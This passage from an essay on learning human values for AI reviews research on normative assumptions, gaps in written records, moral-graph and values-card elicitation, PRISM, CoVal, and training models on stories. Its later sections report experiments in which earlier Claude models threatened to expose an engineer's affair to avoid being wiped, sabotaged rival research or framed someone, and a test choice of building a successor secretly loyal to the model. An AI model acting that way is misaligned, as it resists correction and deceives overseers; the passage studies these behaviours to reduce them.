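If we assume instead that 80% of the cake lovers would write it too, because it is the thing to say, then it stays at

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8) = 20%

She eats the same cake and writes the same sentence in both cases. Only the assumption about how statements relate to values has changed, and we can't tell from her eating or her writing which assumption is right. The figure of a quarter for weakness was also an assumption.

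### Assumptions that people share

We make these judgements all the time. If the woman asks her husband to hide the cake, and writes the next morning that she is disgusted with herself, nearly everyone will conclude that she wants to be healthy but gave in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about one another's wants and failings. Since the proof applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would let an AI infer the rest from data.

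Language models may already have something close to such a set. Novels, advice columns and diaries often describe people who do things they regret, and the writers explain in detail how they can tell. A model trained on this material learns that asking someone to hide the cake is a sign of temptation. It also learns that hardly anyone wants the opposite of everything they choose, so it would not seriously offer the third explanation in the table.

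This doesn't contradict the proof. Text is also a kind of behaviour, so it can't establish alone that people's usual way of interpreting each other is correct. Developers who let a model interpret people as people do are adopting a normative assumption, even if they don't call it one. The assumption seems reasonable, since we rely on it with our friends and families. A comment on the LessWrong post *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* recommends studying human values through cautious experimental research, like a soft science, instead of searching for one true formula that an AI could safely maximise. Researchers who take this approach can start with common assumptions and revise them when they lead to bad predictions or complaints.

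The approach works best where people agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture have also disagreed about which answer to a choice problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions affects how people assess their own values. Most readers would accept that the woman with the cake suffers from weakness of will, but they would disagree about a woman who gives a tenth of her income to her church while her children wear old shoes. Some would say the giving reflects her deepest value, while others would attribute it to pressure from the congregation. A model that has learned everybody's assumptions can describe both interpretations, but it can't fairly choose between them by relying on a majority view.

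In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue against training a model to match observed human behaviour before its release, though they accept using such observations to explain and adjust it afterwards. They think people are fairly good at setting out rational principles but rather bad at following them, so they want developers to build in explicit principles. They also cite research in which the preferences people showed while talking to language models differed from those they had stated in an earlier survey. On this view, we should take the woman at her word about health. That is sensible when the choice is about cake, but it relies heavily on whoever writes the principles. If Wentworth is right that some rules spread because they make children easier to manage, a list of principles could include such rules, and the behaviour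 of people who ignore them might be the only sign that something was wrong.

### What never gets written down

Even a reader with perfect assumptions can interpret only what somebody wrote. Rodemann and colleagues list problems of this kind from survey research. Some people refuse to take part or can't, and they often differ systematically from those who do. Others take part but skip sensitive questions. These biases don't shrink as the sample grows.

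Diaries and posts have the same problem, because nobody draws writers at random. Suppose 30% of people care above all about being left in peace, and that they write a tenth as much as everyone else. Their share of the text is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 4%

The share remains 4% whether the collection holds a thousand pages or a trillion. If developers knew the figures, they could restore the balance by counting each of these people's words ten times. In practice they would have to estimate how much people write by using another source, such as a survey, which the same people might not answer. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of people who write nothing.

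When only a small share of written accounts reflect a value, a model can still learn that the value exists, but it will have more trouble learning how common it is. A model needs only a few good accounts by solitary people to learn what they care about. But if it treats a new user like the average writer, it will keep suggesting clubs and group holidays to someone who wants a quiet house.

Ranking algorithms add another distortion. Milli and colleagues warn that these algorithms change what people write by rewarding some kinds of post. A model trained on years of such posts would learn partly from people who had discovered that anger gets attention, and very little from people who wrote one mild post, got no response and gave up.

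Other values go unwritten because they seem too obvious to mention. Heylighen's example is the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and didn't think to add that he still wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved. Heylighen thinks that most human values are implicit in this way, and that people can put only a small part of them into words. This is in tension with his confidence in text, although a text can reflect a value that its author never states.

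People tend to write about obvious values when someone violates them. The legend of Midas is an example, since it records what he forgot to say. Families seldom write to a hospital to say they expect a nurse to tell them when their father dies, but they write a long complaint if they learn of his death from the bill. Complaints, court judgments and tragedies probably record many values that contented people never mention. They will help less with values that nobody has yet had a chance to violate, and a powerful new technology may create that chance.

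Shame also keeps things out of the written record. Wentworth describes men who hid their attraction to other men because everyone around them condemned it, and who felt alone as a result. A model trained only on the signed letters of such a society might conclude that hardly anyone had these feelings. Anonymity helps to some extent. One commenter on Wentworth's post cited online surveys, each with tens of thousands of respondents, and estimated from a graph of the older one that about a third were interested in giving or receiving pain. People who answer surveys about fetishes probably aren't typical, so the true figure could be much lower, but it must still be far higher than anyone would guess from memoirs. A hidden desire may or may not be a value, but people can also hide values in the strict sense, such as a religious faith that would get them fired.

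Shame isn't the only reason people keep things to themselves. The girl has never told anyone how she arranges her pillows because nobody would have a reason to ask. Much of what makes someone's day good may go unmentioned for the same reason. Missing these details would rarely matter for a model that gives career advice, but it could matter a great deal for one that runs a care home.

The hardest gap to fill seems to be the experience of people who can't write, including some care home residents. Infants, people with advanced dementia, and many people who never learned to write appear in written accounts mainly through those who look after them, study them or govern them. The wounded men in Luard's diary also appear only in her words. She could report what they said and did, but not what they chose to keep from a nurse. A model trained on a million nurses' memoirs would learn what nurses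 believe dying patients want. If most nurses think that nobody should die alone, they may describe a man who turns his face to the wall as frightened, when he might have wanted them to leave.

Outsiders' accounts can be sympathetic and still get things wrong. In Harry Collins's imitation games, the players with normal colour vision had rarely listened to colour-blind people, and they did badly at passing as colour-blind. A model that had read only what people with normal colour vision write about colour blindness would start with the same disadvantage. More writing by the same outsiders wouldn't remove it, and could make the model more confident of their mistakes. Someone could interview people who can speak but don't write. To learn about the man facing the wall, a model would have to rely on the nurse's account, whatever he told his family beforehand, and the few people who came close to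 dying and recovered enough to describe what they had wanted.

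## Collecting values by asking about past choices

An interviewer could have asked Luard what she was thinking about when she decided to take lilac to the graves, and her answer might have made clear a value that her diary only hints at. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe Moral Graph Elicitation, a way to collect such answers from hundreds of people with a language model as the interviewer. They want developers to train models on the results.

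Their definition of a value comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Values are criteria people use to choose that aren't merely instrumental. Suppose you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. You check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something you cherish about friendship.

The method then breaks a value down into the things a person pays attention to when choosing. This helps distinguish people who mean different things by the same word. Of three people who say they value honesty, one may check how strong her evidence is, another may look for ways her listener could misunderstand her, and the third may notice whether her words feel true as she says them. A doctor who focused on the strength of her evidence would tell a patient how uncertain the prognosis is, while one who focused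 on possible misunderstandings would ask the patient what she had understood.

A list of this kind could also show where a slogan is too general. A nurse who says that nobody should die alone might stay with a dying man who has turned away and wants her to leave. If an interviewer asked what she noticed when staying had gone well, she might mention whether a patient's hand relaxed when she took it. A model that had learned to look for such signs would be better able to judge when to suggest leaving a patient alone.

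### From a slogan to a card

In the trial, each participant picked one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and one from a person asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask for a story from the participant's life or about someone they admired.

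The researchers had a model rate how ideological people's first replies were, and they published the interview that began with the most ideological reply to the abortion question. The participant, a Christian, said the girl shouldn't have an abortion because life is sacred and she would be committing murder. When the model asked for a personal story, the participant answered with the commandment not to kill. The model then asked for a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She said that in college, when she was already a Christian, she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself.

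The model asked what stood out when she looked back. She said that her faith had matured and she was no longer pro-choice. She remembered how scared and worried she had been, and that she hadn't fully considered the outcome. She said she now thinks about how others would feel and turns to the Bible for guidance. The model asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

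It then wrote a "values card", a short text with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. The card was called "Religious Adherence", and its summary was that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It told ChatGPT to attend to:

- situations where the user's beliefs guide their decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing that come from following religious principles
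- actions that fit the user's beliefs
- the consequences of not following them

She said this was exactly right if the user was a Christian, but that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The model replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, then asked whether she was satisfied with it. She said no. It asked again, this time about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The model thanked her for submitting her value, but the card doesn't include her condition.

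The interview did go beyond the slogan, to a frightened student and the woman who later judged her. The card leaves out almost all of this, including her fear and her concern for others. Its references to loyalty and blessing came from the model, since she never spoke of either. The card also omits her claim that abortion is wrong, so ChatGPT could follow it and help a Christian whose church accepts abortion to act on that belief. The model's reassurance is hard to reconcile with the study's aim of collecting values for a model that talks to everybody.

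Klingefjord and colleagues count the disappearance of her opening statement as a success because they want to filter out ideology and find the personal value underneath. That makes sense for a phrase someone has picked up and never thought about. But this participant came to her view by looking back at her own life and changing her mind, so she might stand by it on reflection. Filtering out slogans can therefore also remove convictions that sound like them.

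### Which values are wiser

The system then combined cards that seemed to express the same value. It showed the participant the existing card instead of the new one and asked how well that card represented them. In a later check, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. The trial ended with 85 different cards.

Participants then judged which cards were wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

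In one of the parenting stories, the character starts out wanting to instil discipline. He realises that he really wanted a sense of achievement and growth, and that curiosity can lead there more effectively. Participants agreed that this was a gain in wisdom. They saw igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment as different goods, with neither wiser than the other.

When most participants agreed about a story, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise card to the wiser one. The result is the moral graph, with 100 arrows. To find the best card for each context they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. In a simple version, every card gets 1 point plus 85% of the score of each card that points to it. (A card that points to several others divides its contribution between them.) Suppose that cards for discipline and for strict rules both point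 to curiosity, and that curiosity points to a card about understanding the child. Then

curiosity = 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7

understanding = 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3

Understanding ranks first, although only one card points to it and two point to curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to name the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals. The method lets an insight that few people share outrank popular opinion. But one arrow near the top can also decide the outcome, and each arrow is based on people's reactions to a story that a model wrote.

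The researchers offer one piece of evidence that values grounded in relevant experience rise in the ranking. A model found 60 interviews in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in them was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% (about 13 interviews). As the researchers added more participants' judgements, its card climbed the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging because the method had no information about who had relevant experience, but it is a single card, and the 60 interviews produced 20 different values. The woman who would have had an abortion in college also has relevant experience, and it led her to a very different view. Her card ended up below one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which asks ChatGPT to consider the user's personal relationship with her faith and her conscience.

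### What 500 people thought of the process

The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, on Pol.is, a website where participants submit comments and vote on one another's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than Pol.is on every question compared.

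These figures show that people liked the process, but they are weaker evidence that the cards were accurate. Someone who just spent a quarter of an hour with an attentive interviewer may feel well represented even if the card is inaccurate, and the people on Pol.is had no interviewer. Forer's students thought a sketch from an astrology book described them well. A good check would be to give some participants a card from somebody else's interview on the same question and see how many accept it as their own.

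One result from the trial suggests that such a check is worth doing. From a mix of cards from their own question and the other two, participants picked the ones it would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations, but many of the cards may instead be too general to fit one question better than another.

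The trial also showed participants their own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their card's position was fair. An appendix describes the same figure as the share of people who endorsed the wiser card over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because someone can think the position is fair and still prefer their own card.

The stories are probably the weakest part of the method. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change of values would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway readers. They could measure this effect by having GPT-4 write a second set in which the characters move the opposite way, from curiosity to discipline. If most readers thought those characters had grown wiser too, the arrows would depend more on how the stories were written than on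 the values.

The interviews ask people what they paid attention to when they made a choice, but people don't always know what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no idea that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. Participants could also lie, though Klingefjord and colleagues expect values to be hard to fake, because only someone who regularly acts on a value knows what to look for. That may hold for people who repeat a slogan from a speech, but the swindler with the fake relics has watched mourners closely for years and could describe what they attend to better than many mourners could. The researchers say their method is meant for well-meaning participants and leave bad actors for later work.

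They were also unsure how well it would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China, or on questions where one side can win only if the other loses. A graph is only a record, and they hadn't yet trained a model on one. They were working on this with a new, larger graph and hoped to learn whether people would prefer the resulting model.

### The case against loose text

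The three of them later wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* with many other researchers. The paper criticises two common ways of recording values: revealed preference, and plain text with no agreed structure, such as a list of principles for a model to follow.

Part of the criticism is that the same words can support different actions. Suppose developers tell a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas and leave the questions to the student. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which is right, and the model may choose differently next time. If the developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the model may stop giving any medical advice.

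Free-form text also makes it hard to tell what a person values. Someone who writes "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values" may be showing which side they are on, or using shorthand for a complicated position on community safety or child welfare. When a person works out their values in a long conversation with a model, their own beliefs become hard to separate from the model's suggestions that they accepted.

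That last criticism also applies to values cards. The model brought up confidence and alignment with the Christian participant's values, and she simply agreed. *Full-Stack Alignment* cites Moral Graph Elicitation as a good example of a structured approach, but the model's words still ended up in her card.

### What people mean by truthful

PRISM, a 2023 dataset about what people want from AI, provides evidence that people use the same word for different things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed how 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries answered one PRISM question. It asked them to imagine they were instructing an AI how to behave and to answer in two to five sentences.

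Truthfulness was by far the most common request, from 49% of participants. Friendliness and care came next, at 23%. Most of those who wanted truthfulness used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate", but others explained what they meant:

- Some wanted the AI to present all sides, so that users could make up their own minds.
- Some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or by a consensus of experts.
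- A smaller group wanted claims that had gone through a process such as peer review.

Other participants wanted the AI to tell them things that were unpopular or politically incorrect. These requests can conflict. For example, a cancer patient might ask whether a herbal tea helps with nausea when experts agree it doesn't. An AI that follows the experts would say only that it doesn't help. One that presents all sides would add that some patients are convinced it works. A person who distrusts official opinion might find the first answer untruthful, and a doctor might say the same of the second.

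Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that people who ask for truthfulness define it differently. This is true of those who gave a definition, but most didn't, and someone who writes "be accurate" might accept any of the three definitions. The answers were also hard to code. When a second person independently coded a tenth of them, the two coders' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Still, the same ambiguity probably affects much of what people ask for. *PRISM-X* (2026), which groups people's wishes for AI, separates being factually correct, not lying and admitting uncertainty.

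The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as the first things that came to people's minds. Nobody asked for meaning in life, a sense of belonging or forgiveness. This doesn't show that nobody values these things, because the question was about how an AI should behave. An interviewer who asked about a hard choice in someone's past would be much more likely to hear about them.

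### Cards are text too

*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that a loose sentence doesn't specify when it applies or what a model should do when it conflicts with another sentence. This can't be an objection to language as such, because a values card is also text. A moral graph adds the missing information by giving each arrow a context and showing which card people thought wiser in that context.

But putting text into a format doesn't make it precise. "Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs" is as vague as "be helpful", since Christians disagree about what their beliefs require. Ordinary prose can be very specific. A developer could write that when a student asks for exam answers, the model should explain the ideas without answering the questions, unless the teacher has allowed help. *Full-Stack Alignment* itself makes an exception for law, which is largely prose but has precedents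 and agreed methods of interpretation.

*Full-Stack Alignment* also grants that text is flexible, easy to update and accessible to people without technical training. These advantages matter because people can correct a record of their values only if they can read it. The Christian participant wanted to add the condition that the card should apply only to Christians, which would have taken a few words in a plain paragraph. A Muslim reader could then have seen the condition and argued against it. The finished card doesn't show this disagreement, so both of them might approve it without knowing what the other meant.

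Klingefjord and colleagues consider the simpler option of telling a model to be wise and relying on what it has already learned from human writing. They think this might work, but nobody could then inspect the model's values or tell whether it had learned the best ones or only the average. This is a reason to write values down, whether in a clear paragraph or on a card. Some developers already train models on a written constitution. To test whether structure helps, researchers could give one model a graph and another a few pages of prose based on the same interviews, then ask the participants which model better handles cases that neither the graph nor the prose covers.

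### Thick description at scale

In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) want to keep far more context than a card does. They build on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of thick description. One of their examples is the Kula Ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the goods traded would make this look pointless. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski explained it by describing how the islanders saw the objects as signs of achievement and standing.

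In the past, only people could write such descriptions, so large institutions relied on numbers. A hospital counts readmissions because it can't have an anthropologist study every patient. Kommers and colleagues propose that language models do some of this work together with human experts. In the version they find most promising, a model reads a body of text, identifies the themes that matter, and writes a guide for recognising each one. It then scores every passage, perhaps from 0 to 3, and human coders check a sample.

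Applying this to wartime diaries might produce a guide to how nurses cared for the dead. The guide could explain why it mattered that the crosses carried names, and Luard's entry about the lilac might score 3. The score would lack the thickness of the explanation, and a busy institution would be tempted to keep only the score. Kommers and colleagues themselves warn against this, insisting that what something means and how much it means are separate questions.

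They also want descriptions to combine two points of view that Geertz distinguished. A gambler talks about a slot machine and hitting it big, while an AI researcher describes the same situation as a bandit problem with sparse rewards. A model can write in either style, but it has no experience of gambling to draw on, so the gambler has to supply the first point of view. The paper focuses more on what things mean within a culture than on what they mean to one person, which is often what we want to learn from a diary.

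*Meaning Is Not A Metric* is a position paper and doesn't test a system. It cites *Full-Stack Alignment* as a related effort. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes a common structure so that values stay recognisable as they pass from users to companies and governments, whereas Kommers and colleagues think that standardisation strips out the context that gives an act its meaning. They also acknowledge that if their approach succeeds, a state could interpret its citizens' writing deeply enough to search it for forbidden thoughts.

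### OpenAI's record of reasons

OpenAI has tested a narrower approach. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to a sensitive question. They then rated each of six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own, which no other participant saw. Each person did this for up to 20 questions.

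One question came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to know how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some criteria called for a clear moral objection, and others for a neutral, non-judgemental answer. The full dataset includes both kinds. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and for this question it leaves out both kinds. Under its criteria, the AI should warn the manager about the law, challenge the stereotype, point out the benefits of having women in leadership, and not encourage job adverts aimed at men. The shorter version is easier to apply, but it doesn't show that people disagreed about whether to condemn the manager.

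To score an answer against the full dataset, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion that it meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

A criterion that 16 people rated at 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12, while one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 contributes 10. One person's strong feeling can therefore count for nearly as much as the milder view of 16 others. This helps people with unusual experiences, but also anyone who gives everything a 10.

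In a follow-up, 982 participants preferred the higher-scoring of two new answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores agreed with the group's combined ranking on about three quarters of comparisons. These results suggest that the criteria capture some of what people want from an answer, although people differ too much for any single score to predict each person's preferences well.

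CoVal records what people want an answer to contain, but not their life experiences. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the AI should point out the drawbacks for women. The person who wanted this may have grown up in a polygynous household or may never have met anyone who did, but the criterion has the same weight in the dataset either way.

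### What happens to the nurse's mother

To compare these formats, suppose a woman whose father is dying asks an AI whether she needs to go to the hospital tonight. To decide how the AI should answer, we ask a nurse who stays late because her own mother died alone.

| Format | What it might record | What it would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Encourage relatives to come if they can | When this is bad advice |
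| Values card | Look for signs that the father wants company, and for things the daughter still wants to tell him | The nurse's mother |
| Thick description | What it means to sit with the dying on this ward and in this family, including the nurse's story | A quick answer to the daughter's question |
| CoVal criterion | "Mention that he may die sooner than expected", rated 9 | Her reason, and how she would answer a different question |

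The nurse's story about her mother helps show how far the value extends. Another nurse might have the same card because her father died while his relatives quarrelled round the bed, and she would be quicker to suggest that the daughter stay at home if the family is fighting. Klingefjord and colleagues say that people can trace each winning card back to what participants said, so someone checking the card could find both stories in the transcripts, but a model trained only on the card would have neither.

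### Lived experience in the design of AI

The nurse could also correct the AI directly if its developers kept consulting her. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for consulting people with relevant experience at every stage, from deciding what problem to solve to monitoring the system in use. For example, people with first-hand knowledge of a condition or culture would help label examples that outsiders might misread. After release, users could keep diaries of how the system affects them.

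Gautam and colleagues don't test whether this produces better systems. They apply the framework to others' existing research and leave large-scale validation for future work. In one case, an automatic grader for a programming course sometimes marked wrong answers as right, and students who received positive feedback were less likely to read the details. Gautam and colleagues attribute the problem to a design that left out students' experience. That is plausible, but nobody built a second grader with the students' help to see whether students learned more.

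Another of their cases is AMIE, an AI system for diagnostic conversations, which they praise for focusing on the experience of patients and clinicians. But the patients who rated it were actors, and the system trained partly on simulated consultations. Actors can judge whether a doctor listened and explained things clearly, but the developers would have had to ask real patients what it is like to wait for a diagnosis and what they came to care about while waiting.

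## Training models on stories and explanations

Developers can put a record of what people value, such as a diary or a values card, in a model's prompt, as Park and colleagues did with their interviews. But a different prompt would then produce different behaviour. Several groups have instead trained models on stories and explanations, then checked whether the models' behaviour changed.

In 2016, before today's language models, Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed that machines could learn values from stories, much as children do. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes their system, Quixote, which extracted typical sequences of events from crowdsourced stories and rewarded a machine for acting like the protagonist. A robot fetching a prescription as fast as possible might rob the pharmacy, but Quixote would reward it for waiting in line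 and paying. In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested the system in a simple simulated pharmacy. Riedl called it a "primitive first step", suited to robots with a limited purpose.

### AI characters that behave well

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared language models that differed in how their training text portrayed AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For others, the researchers added synthetic documents, which a model writes for use as training data. These made up about 1% of the total. Some showed AI systems behaving well when the stakes are high, and others showed them behaving badly.

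To test the results, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned with what developers want and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

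The researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 questions, which were based mostly on articles. The documents were written in forms such as research papers, news reports and science fiction, and showed an AI making a similar choice and why it rejected the alternative. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook.

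The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The last column gives the rate on the article questions after the researchers fine-tuned every model in the same way to act as an assistant and told it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the researchers changed | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 40% | 34% |
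| Removed most text about AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Added bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Added bad examples at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Added good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Added good examples at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Good examples had a large effect, including on the textbook questions. Bad examples had little effect when the researchers spread them through training but a large effect when added at the end. Oddly, after fine-tuning, the model with bad examples spread through its training did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training, but they say much about these dynamics remains unexplained.

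These quantities bear on Alexander's objection that one person's writing is a negligible part of the training data. The examples spread through training came to 5.5 billion tokens, or about 825 lifetimes of the imaginary writer who puts 5 million words online. Those added at the end came to 500 million tokens, or 75 lifetimes, and had as much effect after fine-tuning. Developers can therefore get a large effect from far less text by choosing when the model trains on it, but a diarist can't control that timing.

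### What a choice between two options can show

With two options, a model that guesses at random picks the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% is not far from guessing. Suppose a model understands a share k of the questions and always picks the aligned action on those, but guesses on the rest. Its rate of misaligned choices is

(1 − k) / 2

which gives 45% if k is 10%, and 9% if k is 82%. A fall from 45% to 9% could therefore mean that the documents taught the model what the questions were about, without changing its inclinations at all.

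Guessing alone can't explain these results, because it never produces a rate well above 50%, and bad examples at the end of training produced 74%. The documents can evidently shift a model's choices in either direction. But given the formula, the ordinary model's 45% may not reflect a stable tendency to misbehave.

It's also fairly easy to tell which answer a developer would want, so the swindler who sells fake relics would get most of the questions right. Tice and colleagues say that the questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. Such predictions are fairly close to conduct, because a language model acts by producing the text it predicts for its character. But choosing a multiple-choice answer is much easier than turning down an advantage halfway through a long task, and these small models couldn't have carried out such a task.

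Other models reached similar scores without training on these documents. For example, OLMo 2 7B, a public model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time when given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Its developers used different data and more extensive later training, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that a model doesn't need stories about good AI to do well on this test.

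The effect was also fairly narrow. On a personality test, the good examples lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy before fine-tuning, but hardly changed traits such as agreeableness. The models had learned how AI systems behave in a certain kind of dilemma, which is less than learning a value, if a value is something that guides a person throughout their life.

### Giving the reasons for good conduct

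Anthropic has tested related methods on much more capable models. In one test scenario, a model working through a company's email reads that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. Other scenarios give the model a chance to sabotage a rival's research or frame somebody for a crime.

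*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop this. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which a model faced a temptation much like those in the tests and didn't give in. This lowered Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across the three kinds of test only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new examples while giving the model extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training and kept the responses. The model again resisted every temptation in these examples, but its responses more often explained the ethical reasons. Training on them lowered misconduct to about 3%.

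This is good evidence that examples of right action can teach more when they include reasons, but the reasons alone may not have made the difference. In the one pair of responses that Kutasov and colleagues quote, both models refuse to cheat and mention a principle. In the response written with extra instructions, the model also defers more to rules and considers raising the matter through proper channels. A cleaner test would change each response only by deleting the sentences that give reasons.

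Another dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a man who runs security for a power grid wants to let software cut off more of the network without human approval, because attacks are moving faster than his staff can respond. Claude helps him think through the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%. The earlier method needed about 85 million tokens to do the same, although its examples were much more similar to the test.

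The advice worked only after Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no special training. So the text had to express the particular values the developer wanted, and do it well, rather than just discuss ethics.

Training a model on unedited life stories is a problem because a memoir may give excellent reasons for some choices and poor excuses for others. Developers could select or rewrite memoirs to fit a constitution, but the model would then learn the constitution's values, and the writer's life would illustrate them.

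### Stories with an inner monologue

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude misbehaved in the tests partly because the scenarios read like the opening of a thriller. In much science fiction, an AI in such a position turns against people, and a model trained on these stories may continue the scenario in the same way. In one test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. This fits their explanation, because later training had associated good conduct with the name Claude.

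They therefore wrote new stories for the model to learn from, or rather had models write them. The first set, 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that follow the constitution, reduced misconduct although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other tests. The researchers also generated documents that discuss the constitution in the form of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. A large collection of such documents combined with stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. (These figures cover blackmail alone, whereas the 22% in the earlier experiment was an average over three kinds of misconduct.)

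About 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, come closest in form to a first-person account. They narrate a character's inner monologue and how the character deals with its emotions. The character sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism, or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Many of the stories are about ordinary exchanges with users.

Kutasov and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, a story can show why a character acts as well as what it does, so it can teach a model how to make decisions. Second, they think what a model has learned about characters comes largely from human psychology. If a model learns that the assistant is a character with good mental health, the assistant may also take on the other qualities that usually go with it in people.

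Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure why. They believe the psychological content matters, but say any stories about kind, ethical AI might have worked. They don't report comparing these stories with versions that describe the same actions but leave out the AI's inner life. That comparison would show whether the monologues helped.

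Tice and colleagues got much worse results with fiction. They added AI characters to novels in the public domain, giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and loyal AI companion, for example. They also tried stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special symbol. Neither set came close to the documents written for particular dilemmas. (Aaron Silverbook's group, which generated the 5,000 novels about friendly AI, supplied stories for part of this work.)

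Length may explain some of the difference between the two groups' results. The rewritten novels averaged about 170,000 tokens each and the stories about the special character about 12,000, compared with about 2,500 for Anthropic's stories about mental health. Tice and colleagues point out that most of a long story is plot, scenery and other characters. They also suggest that their small models may have been unable to apply lessons from gentle stories to dangerous situations. Their successful documents had another advantage over the novels because they closely matched the test questions.

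A memoir is more like the novels than the short stories. Luard's diary covers trains, food, weather and shelling as well as the graves, and mentions the lilac in only a few lines. These details help a reader understand her, but they may dilute the effect on a model's conduct if developers train on whole books.

### Reciting a value and acting on it

A model could memorise a constitution and still ignore it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by training models on different amounts and mixtures of documents. The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values, and blackmailed less. The researchers conclude that the models had partly internalised the constitution. However, training on more documents could improve both recall and conduct, so the correlation doesn't show that better recall causes better conduct.

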